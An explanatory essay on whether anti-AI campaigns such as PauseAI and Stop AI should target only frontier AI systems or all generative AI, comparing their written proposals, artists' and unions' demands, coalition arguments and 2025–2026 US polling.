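# Should the anti-AI movement oppose all generative AI or only frontier systems?

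## What each group wants stopped

Since 2023 several groups have campaigned to stop or slow the development of artificial intelligence, but they disagree about how much of it to oppose. PauseAI, a volunteer network founded in 2023 by the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma, wants governments to halt only the training of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Former PauseAI activists started Stop AI in 2024. That group protests mainly in San Francisco and has published a proposal to ban most generative AI, a term that covers any AI that produces text, images, audio, video or code, from small image generators to the largest chatbots. Artists' campaigns and trade unions have other demands, which only partly overlap with these.

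General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, unlike a tool built for one. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would match or exceed people at nearly all mental work, and a superintelligence would be far more capable than any human in nearly every field. By existential risk, campaigners mean the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Present-day harms are those that AI already causes or is accused of causing, such as lost jobs, unlicensed use of creative work, deepfakes, bias and environmental damage. Proposed laws often set thresholds by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), and 10^25 FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

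A movement can make a narrow demand, to stop only frontier training or superintelligence, or a broad one, to ban or restrict generative AI in general. Groups with different reasons for concern can form a broad coalition behind either demand.

The name "anti-AI movement" is disputed. PauseAI supporters objected to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, commenting underneath that PauseAI is "anti-AGI" and that many of its members are technology enthusiasts. The editors amended the guide to make clear that not every group opposes all forms of AI.

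By PauseAI's account, quoted in Transformer, its leaders refused to let Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter carry out illegal direct action, and the two then set up Stop AI. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, gave the same reason to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, and added: "I kicked them out." The founders did not leave because they wanted to ban more. PauseAI US is a separate organization, as da Rui and Fournes note in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. PauseAI publicly broke with it in 2026 over the conduct of the US leadership, but both groups want an international treaty to pause frontier development.

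### PauseAI's line at GPT-4

PauseAI says in its *FAQ* that it wants to ban "only the development of the largest general-purpose AI systems". It says almost all existing AI and most future models would stay legal. The halt would be international, under a treaty that China would also have to sign, and would last until developers can build provably safe systems under democratic control.

PauseAI's policy proposal (2024) would forbid training any general system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, unless someone can guarantee its safety. A system counts as more powerful if it has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), uses more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. The proposal exempts single-task systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. A few months later, PauseAI (2025) kept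 the limits on size and compute but changed the capability test from a comparison with GPT-4 to a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. That is close to the 86.4% OpenAI had reported for GPT-4.

Every leading chatbot of December 2026 is far more capable than GPT-4, including OpenAI's Astra, which was released in September (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). PauseAI's proposed restriction applies to training, with a separate check for dangerous capabilities before a company deploys a model. PauseAI does not ask anyone to delete existing models such as these, but a company could train a successor only with a guarantee of safety, which PauseAI believes nobody can yet give.

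The threshold marked the frontier in 2023, but it would now also catch mid-market models well behind the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone has been able to download since December 2024, uses about 37 billion parameters for each fragment of text and learned from 14.8 trillion fragments. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per fragment, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of PauseAI's limit. The model's total of 671 billion parameters is also under the size limit. Yet DeepSeek reported a score of about 88% on the MMLU exam. That score alone would bar a laboratory from training such a model today, although by December 2026 few people would call it a frontier system.

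Two of PauseAI's other requests would affect even more systems. PauseAI wants an international agency to approve every training run above a certain size. It suggests a threshold of 1 billion parameters, which many chatbots small enough to run on a phone exceed. This rule would require a license for such training rather than ban it. PauseAI also lists a ban on training AI systems on copyrighted material among measures that would slow progress. Nearly all large generative models were trained on copyrighted text or pictures, so this ban would outlaw the usual way of making image generators, which the pause itself does not cover. PauseAI does not specify whether a license from the copyright holder would make the training lawful.

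### Stop AI's written proposal

Transformer's guide ranks Stop AI as the most radical of the protest groups. Scholars of protest call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank, whether it helps or hurts the moderates. Stop AI is known mostly for its tactics, such as blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, but its written program is radical too.

Stop AI wants governments to ban AGI permanently because, it argues, no experiment could show that such a system will stay safe forever. Governments would shut down all work on general-purpose models (any model at least as capable as GPT-4), destroy the ones that exist, and disband the companies or divisions that make them. They would start by destroying every neural network that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Stop AI would then lower the cap to 10^12 FLOP and phase out all neural networks above it, because better algorithms will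 achieve the same capability with less compute. It first suggests a slow phase-out to keep infrastructure from collapsing, but then favors a swift one because it considers such a collapse better than human extinction. A new federal agency would oversee the ban, and its staff would have to believe that AGI cannot be controlled.

In a separate part of the proposal, on present-day harms, the group asks for an end to AI-generated images, video, audio and text "entirely", and for the destruction of all existing content of this kind. Its reasons are deepfakes, fraud, sexual images of people who never consented, fake statements by politicians and the copying of writers', actors' and artists' work. The law would forbid using an AI tool for a given purpose if most members of a profession voted against that use to protect their jobs. The group would also ban the open release of large models and the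 use of AI for mass surveillance, for censorship, and in any field where biased training data makes it do more harm than good.

In the same document, Stop AI answers the question "Does Stop AI Want to Ban All AI?" with "Not necessarily, just whatever is necessary to keep humanity alive." That answer fits the ban on AGI, but it fits the ban on generated content less well, because the group justifies that ban by citing fraud and theft, not extinction. Read literally, the content ban would also cover machine translation, automatic captions and code suggestions, none of which Stop AI discusses.

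The 10^12 FLOP cap would also rule out almost every useful neural network, even though Stop AI says it would "allow some innovation of domain-specific AI tools", by which it means single-task tools. A network that recognizes handwritten digits is about the smallest exercise in the field. If it has 100,000 parameters and makes ten passes through the standard set of 60,000 training images, the rule of six gives 6 × 100,000 × 60,000 × 10, or 3.6 × 10^11 FLOP, more than a third of the cap. Thirty passes would exceed it. A modest medical classifier, with 25 million parameters and ten passes over 100,000 scans, comes to 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP, or 150 times the cap, and the true figure would be higher because image networks use each parameter many times per picture.

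The mistake seems to come from the proposal's comparison with Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Stop AI describes 10^12 FLOP as similar in power to Watson's 80 teraFLOPs. But Watson's figure is a speed, 80 trillion operations per second, and a training cap limits the total number of operations. Watson could have reached the cap in about an eightieth of a second.

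Other campaigners would allow small tools. *Article IV* of the draft treaty accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would kill everyone, would let anyone train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission. That threshold is ten billion times higher than Stop AI's. The treaty's governing council could vote to allow exceptions above it for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

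### What Stop AI asks for now

The proposal dates from when Stop AI's founders, Reichstadter and Kirchner, were still in the group. Goldman reports that Stop AI said it had removed both of them in 2025. Kirchner's exit followed an alleged assault on Matthew Hall, the group's new leader. By April 2026, the group had five co-leaders, including Valerie Sizemore.

Stop AI's tone changed with its leadership. In July 2025 the group announced a protest at OpenAI under the slogan "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" (Stop AI, 2025). Morgan (2026) reports in *Inside the AI resistance* that Hall thought people who get too scared shut down, and that under him the group began to talk about more than extinction. Wynd Kaufmyn, a member of its leadership council, described to Morgan a broad set of concerns that covers autonomous weapons, surveillance, resource use and job loss. When Kaufmyn, a retired teacher,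 went to jail in 2026 for blocking OpenAI's doors, Kaufmyn's statement in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* included surveillance, lost jobs and suicides as well as the danger that AI systems take control.

Stop AI appears to have widened its complaints while narrowing its headline demand. In January 2026 Stop AI (2026) introduced itself on the social network Bluesky as a group that wants a permanent global ban on developing superintelligence, and in February Morgan gave its goal as a binding international ban on both AGI and superintelligence. Neither statement mentions destroying GPT-4-level models or banning generated content, but neither renounces those demands. The written proposal is therefore good evidence of what the group's founders wanted, but weaker evidence of what its present leaders would ask of a legislature.

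### Four systems under the two proposals

The practical difference shows up most clearly when the two written proposals meet the same systems.

| System | PauseAI's proposal | Stop AI's written proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Image generator | Existing ones stay legal. A new one needs approval above about 1 billion parameters, and could not learn from copyrighted pictures | Illegal to make or use. Governments also destroy its past output |
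| GPT-4-level chatbot | Existing ones stay legal. Training a new one is a borderline case under the MMLU test | Governments destroy it |
| Small medical-scan classifier | Exempt as a single-task system | Over the 10^12 cap, so governments phase it out. Radiologists could also vote it out |
| Next frontier model | Illegal to train until its makers can guarantee safety and it is under democratic control | Illegal forever |

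PauseAI and Stop AI want nearly the same thing for the next frontier model in the near term, and both use GPT-4 and 10^25 FLOP as markers. They differ over whether the ban could ever end, but PauseAI concedes that making such systems safe may be impossible, in which case it would never allow them. The groups differ more in the other three rows of the table. Stop AI would have governments erase a chatbot that PauseAI would leave on the market. The medical classifier is the oddest case, because Stop AI meant to exempt tools of that kind and only its numerical limit would ban them.

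### Groups that ask for less than PauseAI

Several campaigns do not oppose all successors to GPT-4. ControlAI, founded in 2023, lobbies legislators rather than holding demonstrations. Its US executive director, Connor Leahy, told Democracy Now! that governments should "criminalize the creation of superintelligence", as they would a private company's attempt to build a nuclear bomb. He uses the term for fully autonomous systems that can outcompete individuals and groups of people at every task, which excludes ordinary chatbots and image generators.

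In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose 2023 open letter gave PauseAI its name, launched a short statement calling for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition*). The ban would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably. Early signatories include the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and the actor Stephen Fry (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

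The statement has no compute limit and no reference model, which makes it easier to sign and harder to enforce. A company could keep releasing stronger systems every few months and maintain that none of them is a superintelligence, whereas PauseAI's threshold would have stopped it years ago. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) records that marchers in that 2026 campaign want the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause frontier development if every other major laboratory credibly does the same. This is a request to companies, and it binds none of them until all agree. Axios reports that in September 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders combined a bill for a permanent ban on superintelligence with a renewed call for a pause on advanced AI.

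### What artists and unions ask for

The main organizations of the people with the most direct quarrel with generative AI ask for something narrower than an end to all of it. The Human Artistry Campaign, whose slogan is "Stealing Isn't Innovation", brings together the US record companies' association, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and unions of professional athletes. According to Techyes, it wants licensing agreements, proper enforcement, and a right for artists to opt out of having their work train generative AI.

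Since October 2024, tens of thousands of creators have signed a one-sentence statement that calls the unlicensed use of creative works for AI training an unjust threat to livelihoods that "must not be permitted". In Britain in 2025, the creative industries' Make It Fair campaign fought a government plan to let companies train on any work whose owner had not opted out. The campaign wanted companies to ask permission and pay. These creators object to unlicensed training, so the dispute is over the terms of a market in training data, including whether silence should count as consent, and a ban on generative AI would eliminate that market.

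Unions bargain over how AI is used at work. The contract that ended the Writers Guild of America's 2023 strike bars studios from requiring writers to use AI or treating AI output as a writer's work, and requires them to disclose any AI-generated material they give writers. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract requires consent and pay for digital replicas of actors. National Nurses United wants proof that a tool is safe before hospitals adopt it, and wants nurses' judgment to prevail over the software's. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, has asked for stronger bargaining rights, limits on automated surveillance and firing, and a say for workers in how employers introduce AI. Randi Weingarten, who leads one of the two big teachers' unions, spoke to The Verge of "common sense guardrails".

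None of these bodies seeks a ban on generative AI, but some have moved toward the narrow demand. Labor unions took part in a March 2026 joint declaration on human control of AI, according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026), a blog post and so a weaker source, names the AFL-CIO and SAG-AFTRA among the backers and says the text includes an outright prohibition on developing superintelligence. The vote by professions is the item in Stop AI's proposal closest to union practice, but a union contract covers one set of employers and expires, while Stop AI wants a majority vote to bind a whole profession by law.

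Opposition to generative AI as a class also exists outside these organizations. *The AI Resist List*, a 2026 collection of "actions against the empire of AI", singles out the large-scale generative systems that power Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT because of the data, land, energy, labor and water they consume. It also does not oppose all AI, a term it compares to "transportation", which covers both bicycles and rockets. It targets size and corporate power, which puts it somewhere between PauseAI's focus on frontier systems and Stop AI's ban on all generated text and images.

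## The arguments for a narrow demand and for a broad one

A movement has to decide what to demand and, separately, whose support to accept. Holly Elmore describes PauseAI US as a coalition of people who want to pause frontier training "for whatever reason they may have". Elmore says its members include artists angry about copyright, actors who want control over their digital likenesses, climate activists, campaigners against deepfakes, and diplomats worried about inequality between rich and poor countries. Elmore fears extinction most but does not ask the others to share that fear, because Elmore thinks a halt to more powerful models would help with all of these problems.

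Yudkowsky and Soares want equally broad support but offer less in return. Some people would rather have a simple "anti-AI" message that also covers AI art and robotic weapons. On *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page of the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask supporters to pursue those causes separately from superintelligence. Their model is the Cold War, when East and West considered each other a terrible threat but treated nuclear war as a different kind of danger, and cooperated on a direct line between Washington and Moscow and on nonproliferation treaties.

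Elmore tells an illustrator that a pause would be good for illustrators. Yudkowsky and Soares promise the illustrator only survival, which the people who sell image generators also want. Elmore's argument is more attractive, but a pause might not help illustrators as promised.

### What an extra demand costs

Suppose that 60% of a population would back a frontier pause and 50% would back a ban on AI images. If the two opinions are unrelated, 30% would back both. The share could be as high as 50%, if everyone who wants the ban also wants the pause, or as low as 10%, if the two groups overlap as little as possible. The number of people who fully support a combined demand can't exceed the number who support its less popular part.

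People do join campaigns they only partly agree with, though, and demanding a ban on AI images would bring in some who would never march about superintelligence. The extra demand therefore reduces support only if it repels more people than it attracts. It would have repelled the writer Robin Sloan, who joined the 2026 march for a frontier pause but would have stayed away from one about "the diffuse concept of 'AI BAD'". Sloan liked that companies could meet the marchers' demand, and stressed that a pause would not outlaw language models.

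People can support a broad slogan without knowing where the frontier is. In the Reuters article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell complained that the 2023 pause letter did not make clear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. But a law needs definitions even if the slogan is broad, and Stop AI's attempt at a definition would cover medical tools that the group wants to keep.

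### Whether rules for image generators reduce existential risk

In *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (2022), Matthew Barnett warned people who worry about existential risk not to adopt the policies of artists who oppose generative AI. He called these artists "neo-luddites" after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. They were illustrators who had just staged a mass protest on the portfolio site ArtStation, and some wanted to hire a lobbyist to tighten copyright law.

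Barnett reasoned that AI progress depends on computing power, data and better algorithms. A law that restricts only one of these lets the other two continue, and which one it restricts affects what kind of AI developers build. If Congress let companies train only on permissively licensed or public-domain material, models might resemble people from 95 years ago, and researchers could lose data they need to make AI safe. Governments also find it hard to replace a regulatory regime, so a poor law could block a better one. Barnett objected to lobbying for the artists' laws because they seemed better than nothing, but not to telling the artists "I agree with delaying AI, but not for that reason".

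Commenters replied that Barnett had attacked a policy few artists wanted, since most were asking for consent and payment. One of them, who accepted the neo-Luddite label, pointed out that music companies had already won stricter treatment of their recordings. The makers of the music generator Dance Diffusion had trained it under tighter data limits than those used for the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the commenter asked whether anyone thought it less safe as a result. Others argued that any strict data rule would mainly slow the whole field, while the harm to safety research was speculative. Restrictions on image generators might also reduce the revenue that funds riskier research and give courts a precedent for later cases.

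Another commenter worked out when a limit on resources would help, by comparing three amounts of computing power and data:

- The smallest is enough to build world-changing AI with excellent algorithms and no safety measures.
- A larger amount is enough to build it safely.
- The largest, by the commenter's guess, is what today's cruder methods would need, and the result would be unsafe.

A good cap would fall between the two larger amounts, blocking the crude method but allowing the safe one. A cap below the smallest amount would delay development, but if governments then relaxed it gradually, developers could build the unsafe version before the safe one. Copyright law is not designed to set a cap between the two larger amounts, so it would do so only by luck. This supports Barnett's main point, even if the example of public-domain AI is far-fetched.

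Barnett allowed one exception, which was that if very powerful AI were less than five years away, helping "vaguely friendly groups" pass badly designed laws would be desperate but sensible. Four of those five years have passed. But Barnett also expected that politicians would eventually be willing to regulate AI explicitly to prevent extinction, and some are now trying to ban the technology that campaigners fear most. For example, Bernie Sanders's superintelligence bill would pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to his Senate office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Campaigners who can back such a bill have less need to use copyright law as a substitute.

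On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about existential risk, a commenter called Matrice made a similar objection to PauseAI's coalition. Matrice argued that an alliance with copyright lobbyists could strengthen the biggest AI companies, which can afford licensing deals, and hurt independent groups such as EleutherAI, which depend on open datasets. Another commenter answered that a pause "will help all anti-AI causes". Matrice disagreed, arguing that halting only models above a certain size would do almost nothing for people with other worries, and that extending the halt to smaller systems, such as image generators, would barely reduce the risk of extinction.

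Matrice is right about artists and deepfakes. PauseAI would leave existing image generators on the market, so the pause itself would not restore an illustrator's lost commissions or take down a fake video. Elmore's promise is more credible for workers whose jobs only a future model could do, and for people who live where a company would build a data center to train it.

### Drift and capture

PauseAI's leaders know that a broad membership could change the organization. Da Rui and Fournes list "Luddite-coding" among the ways it could fail, meaning that the public comes to see PauseAI as hostile to technology. The warning signs would be press coverage that calls its members Luddites, or supporters who describe themselves in anti-technology terms. Da Rui and Fournes promise "explicit non-association with general anti-AI sentiment". They also fear capture, in which newcomers or outsiders pull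 the movement away from its purpose. To guard against capture, national groups adopt a common charter, and the central organization can revoke their right to use the PauseAI name.

Yet PauseAI also recruits people who share that general sentiment. Its 2026 campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" uses fear of unemployment to start a conversation about extinction. This is consistent with a narrow demand as long as people who join because of unemployment eventually hear about extinction.

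Comments under the post suggest that this does not always happen. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances, and said there was a real risk of the group "simply becoming an anti-AI vehicle". When someone brings up data centers, the Australians try to stick to the facts and return to extinction. A sympathizer who had marched with PauseAI in London complained that neither its speaker there nor its campaigns aimed at members of Parliament had mentioned extinction. These are two people's impressions, and the Australian figure does not show that the group has drifted, since trade unions keep a steady line with members who joined for all sorts of reasons. The British complaint is more serious because it concerns what PauseAI said in public, which its leaders can control.

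Industry could also capture the movement. One commenter passed on a warning that companies would turn a mass movement's energy to their own advantage, as critics say the railroads did with the Interstate Commerce Commission, the agency Congress created in 1887 to regulate them. PauseAI's defenders answered that a precise demand makes this harder. This is a good argument for a narrow demand, and it does not depend on popularity. Anyone can check whether a law stops training above a stated size, but a company could claim that almost any concession satisfies a general call to rein in AI.

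Another commenter, who works on AI safety in France, thought that a public movement about AI was unavoidable and that if PauseAI did not lead it, a group concerned with jobs or copyright would. If so, PauseAI cannot keep general anti-AI sentiment out of politics by staying small.

### The association with violence

Da Rui and Fournes think being associated with violence could destroy the movement's legitimacy unless PauseAI responded quickly. Two incidents have already tested both protest groups.

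In November 2025 Sam Kirchner stormed out of a planning meeting, apparently frustrated that Stop AI was softening its message. Morgan reports that Kirchner came back to ask for access to the group's money and hit Matthew Hall several times after being refused. According to Hall, Kirchner said "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Callers later told police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at OpenAI, and the company told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place. Stop AI expelled Kirchner, who then disappeared.

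In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Goldman reports that the 20-year-old suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI said none of them explicitly called for violence. The suspect had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether talk of violence would lead to a ban, and stopped posting there after being told it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member.

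Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long followed both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it was wrong to blame such acts on the mere existence of the groups, and warned that ignoring the groups' concerns can feed resentment.

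Neither incident suggests that a narrow demand offers protection. Kirchner was upset because Stop AI had begun to talk about more than extinction, and the suspect in the Altman case had spent time on the server of the group with the narrower demand. If rhetoric contributed, the more likely cause is the claim that everyone may soon die, which campaigners against superintelligence make more often than illustrators do. Two cases are too few to prove this, but Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, responded to Kirchner's disappearance by urging activists to stop saying that AGI may kill everyone by 2027.

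### The case for starting with present-day harms

Some of the best-known critics of generative AI oppose the frontier campaign because they reject its account of the danger. The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter, which called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Three days later Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who had written the paper, disowned the letter. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that it focused on imaginary digital minds and overlooked exploited workers, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Mitchell, a co-author, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

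The four wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and model designs and hold them responsible for what their products generate. They also wanted artists, gig workers, migrants and others affected by AI to have a say. DAIR, the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, published the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which sums up the priorities as "transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices". These demands are broad because they would apply to generative systems of any size, but they would regulate the systems without banning them. Stop AI goes much further by proposing a ban on generated text and images.

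In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2024), Alex Hanna of DAIR and the linguist Emily Bender argue that warnings about extinction do harm by drawing regulators' attention away from wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay workers. They note that hundreds of industry leaders signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023, and that company executives made toothless voluntary commitments to President Biden the same summer. These events fit their argument, but they do not show that legislators would have done more about wrongful arrests if nobody had mentioned extinction.

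By 2025 Bender and Hanna's position had hardened. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Duo critically analyzes AI claims in new book* (2025), they argued for a hard line against wide use of AI and advised people to practice "strategic refusal". In May 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on existential risk, they mocked his "descent into doomerism" in an episode of their podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026).

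The philosopher Émile Torres traces the fear to the people who promoted the technology. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, "hyped-up AGI as this messianic thing", Torres said in PopSci's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*. In Torres's account, billionaires believed them, companies started building it, and the same longtermists then became frightened by the speed. In 2024, Gebru and Torres attributed the race for AGI to seven interlocking ideologies, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*. They named the group TESCREAL after the initials of the seven, which include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They recommended building systems for defined tasks that engineers can test, which is close to PauseAI's exemption for single-task tools.

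PauseAI answers the charge that extinction warnings are hype by pointing to the order of events. Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others warned about extinction before today's AI companies had products to sell. Altman wrote a post about the danger in 2015, before founding OpenAI, but when asked about it at a Senate hearing in May 2023, he talked about jobs. OpenAI first mentioned existential risk six days later. PauseAI adds that companies usually play down the dangers of their products because fear invites regulation.

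This is a good reply to the claim that companies invented the warning as marketing. It does not answer Torres, who blames writers outside the companies for making AGI sound so momentous that investors wanted it. A sincere warning could still have helped start the race. Companies could also use it in the way Hanna and Bender describe, by citing a distant danger to avoid rules about a current one.

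Their argument also depends on a claim about what AI can do. In 2024 Hanna and Bender wrote that chatbots lack any ability to reason, and they have questioned whether AGI is possible. The claim about reasoning is now hard to defend, because AI systems have solved mathematical problems that were still open in 2024 and whose answers they could not have copied. Weak capability is therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss the possibility that a superintelligence would escape human control, though these results do not prove that it would. The evidence for wrongful arrests and underpaid workers does not depend on how capable AI is.

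Some politicians on the left now combine the two concerns. Sanders's office presents the superintelligence bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs". Abdul El-Sayed, a progressive politician from Michigan, had proposed a federal agency to oversee AI but decided this was too weak and backed a pause. According to Common Dreams, he said in September 2026 that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt".

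### Who holds power at work

Writers who call themselves Luddites, or who defend the original Luddites, give a different reason for a broad demand. Brian Merchant's *Blood in the Machine* (2023) retells the English revolt as a fight over who would profit from the new machines, and Gavin Mueller's *Breaking Things at Work* (2021) defends workers who resist technology to keep control of their jobs. In *Resisting AI* (2022), Dan McQuillan wants councils of workers and local people to challenge AI systems. Jathan Sadowski, in *The Mechanic and the Luddite* (2025), urges readers to learn how a technology works and whose interests it serves, and to take apart what harms them. Lubrano agrees about the history, writing that the Luddites opposed the unchecked introduction of machines that disrupted their lives and turned to violence after nobody listened.

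On this argument, a demand limited to frontier systems is too narrow, because an employer does not need the world's best model to cut wages. Hanna and Bender describe companies that lay off staff and then rehire them at lower pay to correct a machine's output, and a mediocre model is enough for that. Wynd Kaufmyn, the Stop AI organizer, told Morgan that AI is a problem because "we have corporations running the world".

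Frontier models still matter to workers, because each more capable model lets employers automate jobs that the previous one could not do. A pause would protect some of those jobs but would not settle who controls the tools already in use. An objection to employers' control does not by itself justify banning generative AI, since workers who controlled a translation tool might choose to keep it. Collective bargaining addresses that objection better than either PauseAI's treaty or Stop AI's prohibition, and it can cover small models as well as large ones.

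### Disagreements that a coalition can and cannot settle

Much of the dispute is about tactics. Campaigners can work together even if they disagree about whether a ban on AI images would drive away more people than it attracts, or whether copyright law would slow dangerous research. Artists can lobby for licensing while PauseAI lobbies for a treaty, and both can support a frontier pause without endorsing the rest of each other's demands.

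No such arrangement resolves a disagreement about which risks are real. Geoffrey Hinton considers an AI takeover a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but says bias is happening now and needs urgent attention. Bender and Hanna think the takeover is a fantasy that helps the companies. If they joined a march against extinction, they would be supporting a claim they believe is false and harmful.

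The wording of a narrow demand can affect how readily skeptics accept it. A cap on training compute does not require anyone to believe in superintelligence, so an opponent of data centers could support it to save water and electricity. A ban on superintelligence offers that person much less. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible would expect the ban to stop nothing and see it as free publicity for AI companies.

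## What polls and experiments show

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and most oppose building superintelligence. Pollsters have also asked about systems more powerful than today's, particular uses of AI, and local data centers. None of the polls below asked the same people about both a ban on all generative AI and a ban on frontier systems only, so they don't show how many supporters a movement would gain or lose by changing its demand. Wording also affects the results a great deal. In one poll, support for the same pause fell by two-thirds when the pollster changed the alternative.

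### Slowing AI or stopping it

In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, surveyed 2,140 US adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, a view held by 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. A quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. AP-NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, which usually makes its results more reliable than those of online polls of volunteers.

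Seven months earlier the answer was almost the same. In February, 63% of US adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Other polls vary more:

- Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, found 57% saying "too fast" among 6,594 people in March.
- An Economist/YouGov poll in May put the figure at 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).
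- Half of the voters in a September poll agreed, as Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports.

People who think AI is moving too fast may still not want to stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, gave Americans four options for what US companies should do. About 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while 47% wanted companies to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that month that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Campaigners can accurately cite Quinnipiac's figures to say that 77% want at least a slowdown, but most of those people chose a slowdown over a halt.

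Even the 30% chose an option closer to PauseAI's position than to Stop AI's, because the halt would be temporary and would apply to "powerful" systems. Quinnipiac did not define "powerful", so some respondents may have had today's chatbots in mind and others future systems.

Stop AI's written proposal relies on 2023 polls by the AI Policy Institute, a US group that researches opinion on AI regulation. In those polls, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down and 63% wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence. Neither question was about banning AI-generated images or text, so these results aren't evidence that voters support that part of Stop AI's program.

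### Halting frontier systems and superintelligence

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely US voters on June 10 and 11, is the best recent test of PauseAI's demand. One option would make it illegal to build AI systems more powerful than today's until more research had proved they would be safe. This is close to PauseAI's proposal, except that PauseAI draws the line at GPT-4.

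The institute offered the ban twice, against different alternatives, and did the same with a ban on local data centers.

| Proposed ban | Alternative | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more powerful than today's | No regulation of AI systems | 63% | 17% |
| AI more powerful than today's | Mandatory safety and security standards | 21% | 66% |
| A local data center | Allow it with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
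| A local data center | Allow it with guardrails | 38% | 47% |

Because the same voters answered both questions about powerful AI, subtracting one result from the other shows that at least 42% of the sample chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over mandatory standards. The institute concludes that many supporters of the ban were rejecting an unregulated industry more than asking for prohibition. This holds in both parties, since 64% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans preferred standards to the ban.

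PauseAI can reasonably reply that the standards option would have required companies to prevent their models from evading human control, which nobody yet knows how to do. Most respondents probably assumed that companies could do it. If PauseAI is right, a government that strictly enforced the standards would have to stop new frontier models anyway. The poll therefore shows that voters prefer safety rules to a halt when they can have both safety and progress, but not what they would choose if they couldn't have both.

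In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. The full questions in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) show that respondents saw no argument against this statement and had only to agree, disagree or say they were unsure. People tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. Support for building advanced AI only after someone has shown it to be safe was 82%, 63% or 21%, depending on how the institute asked.

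In a more recent poll, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered US voters in late September. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The firm defined superintelligent AI as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. This definition is close to the campaigners' own, and the question included no promise that the ban would end.

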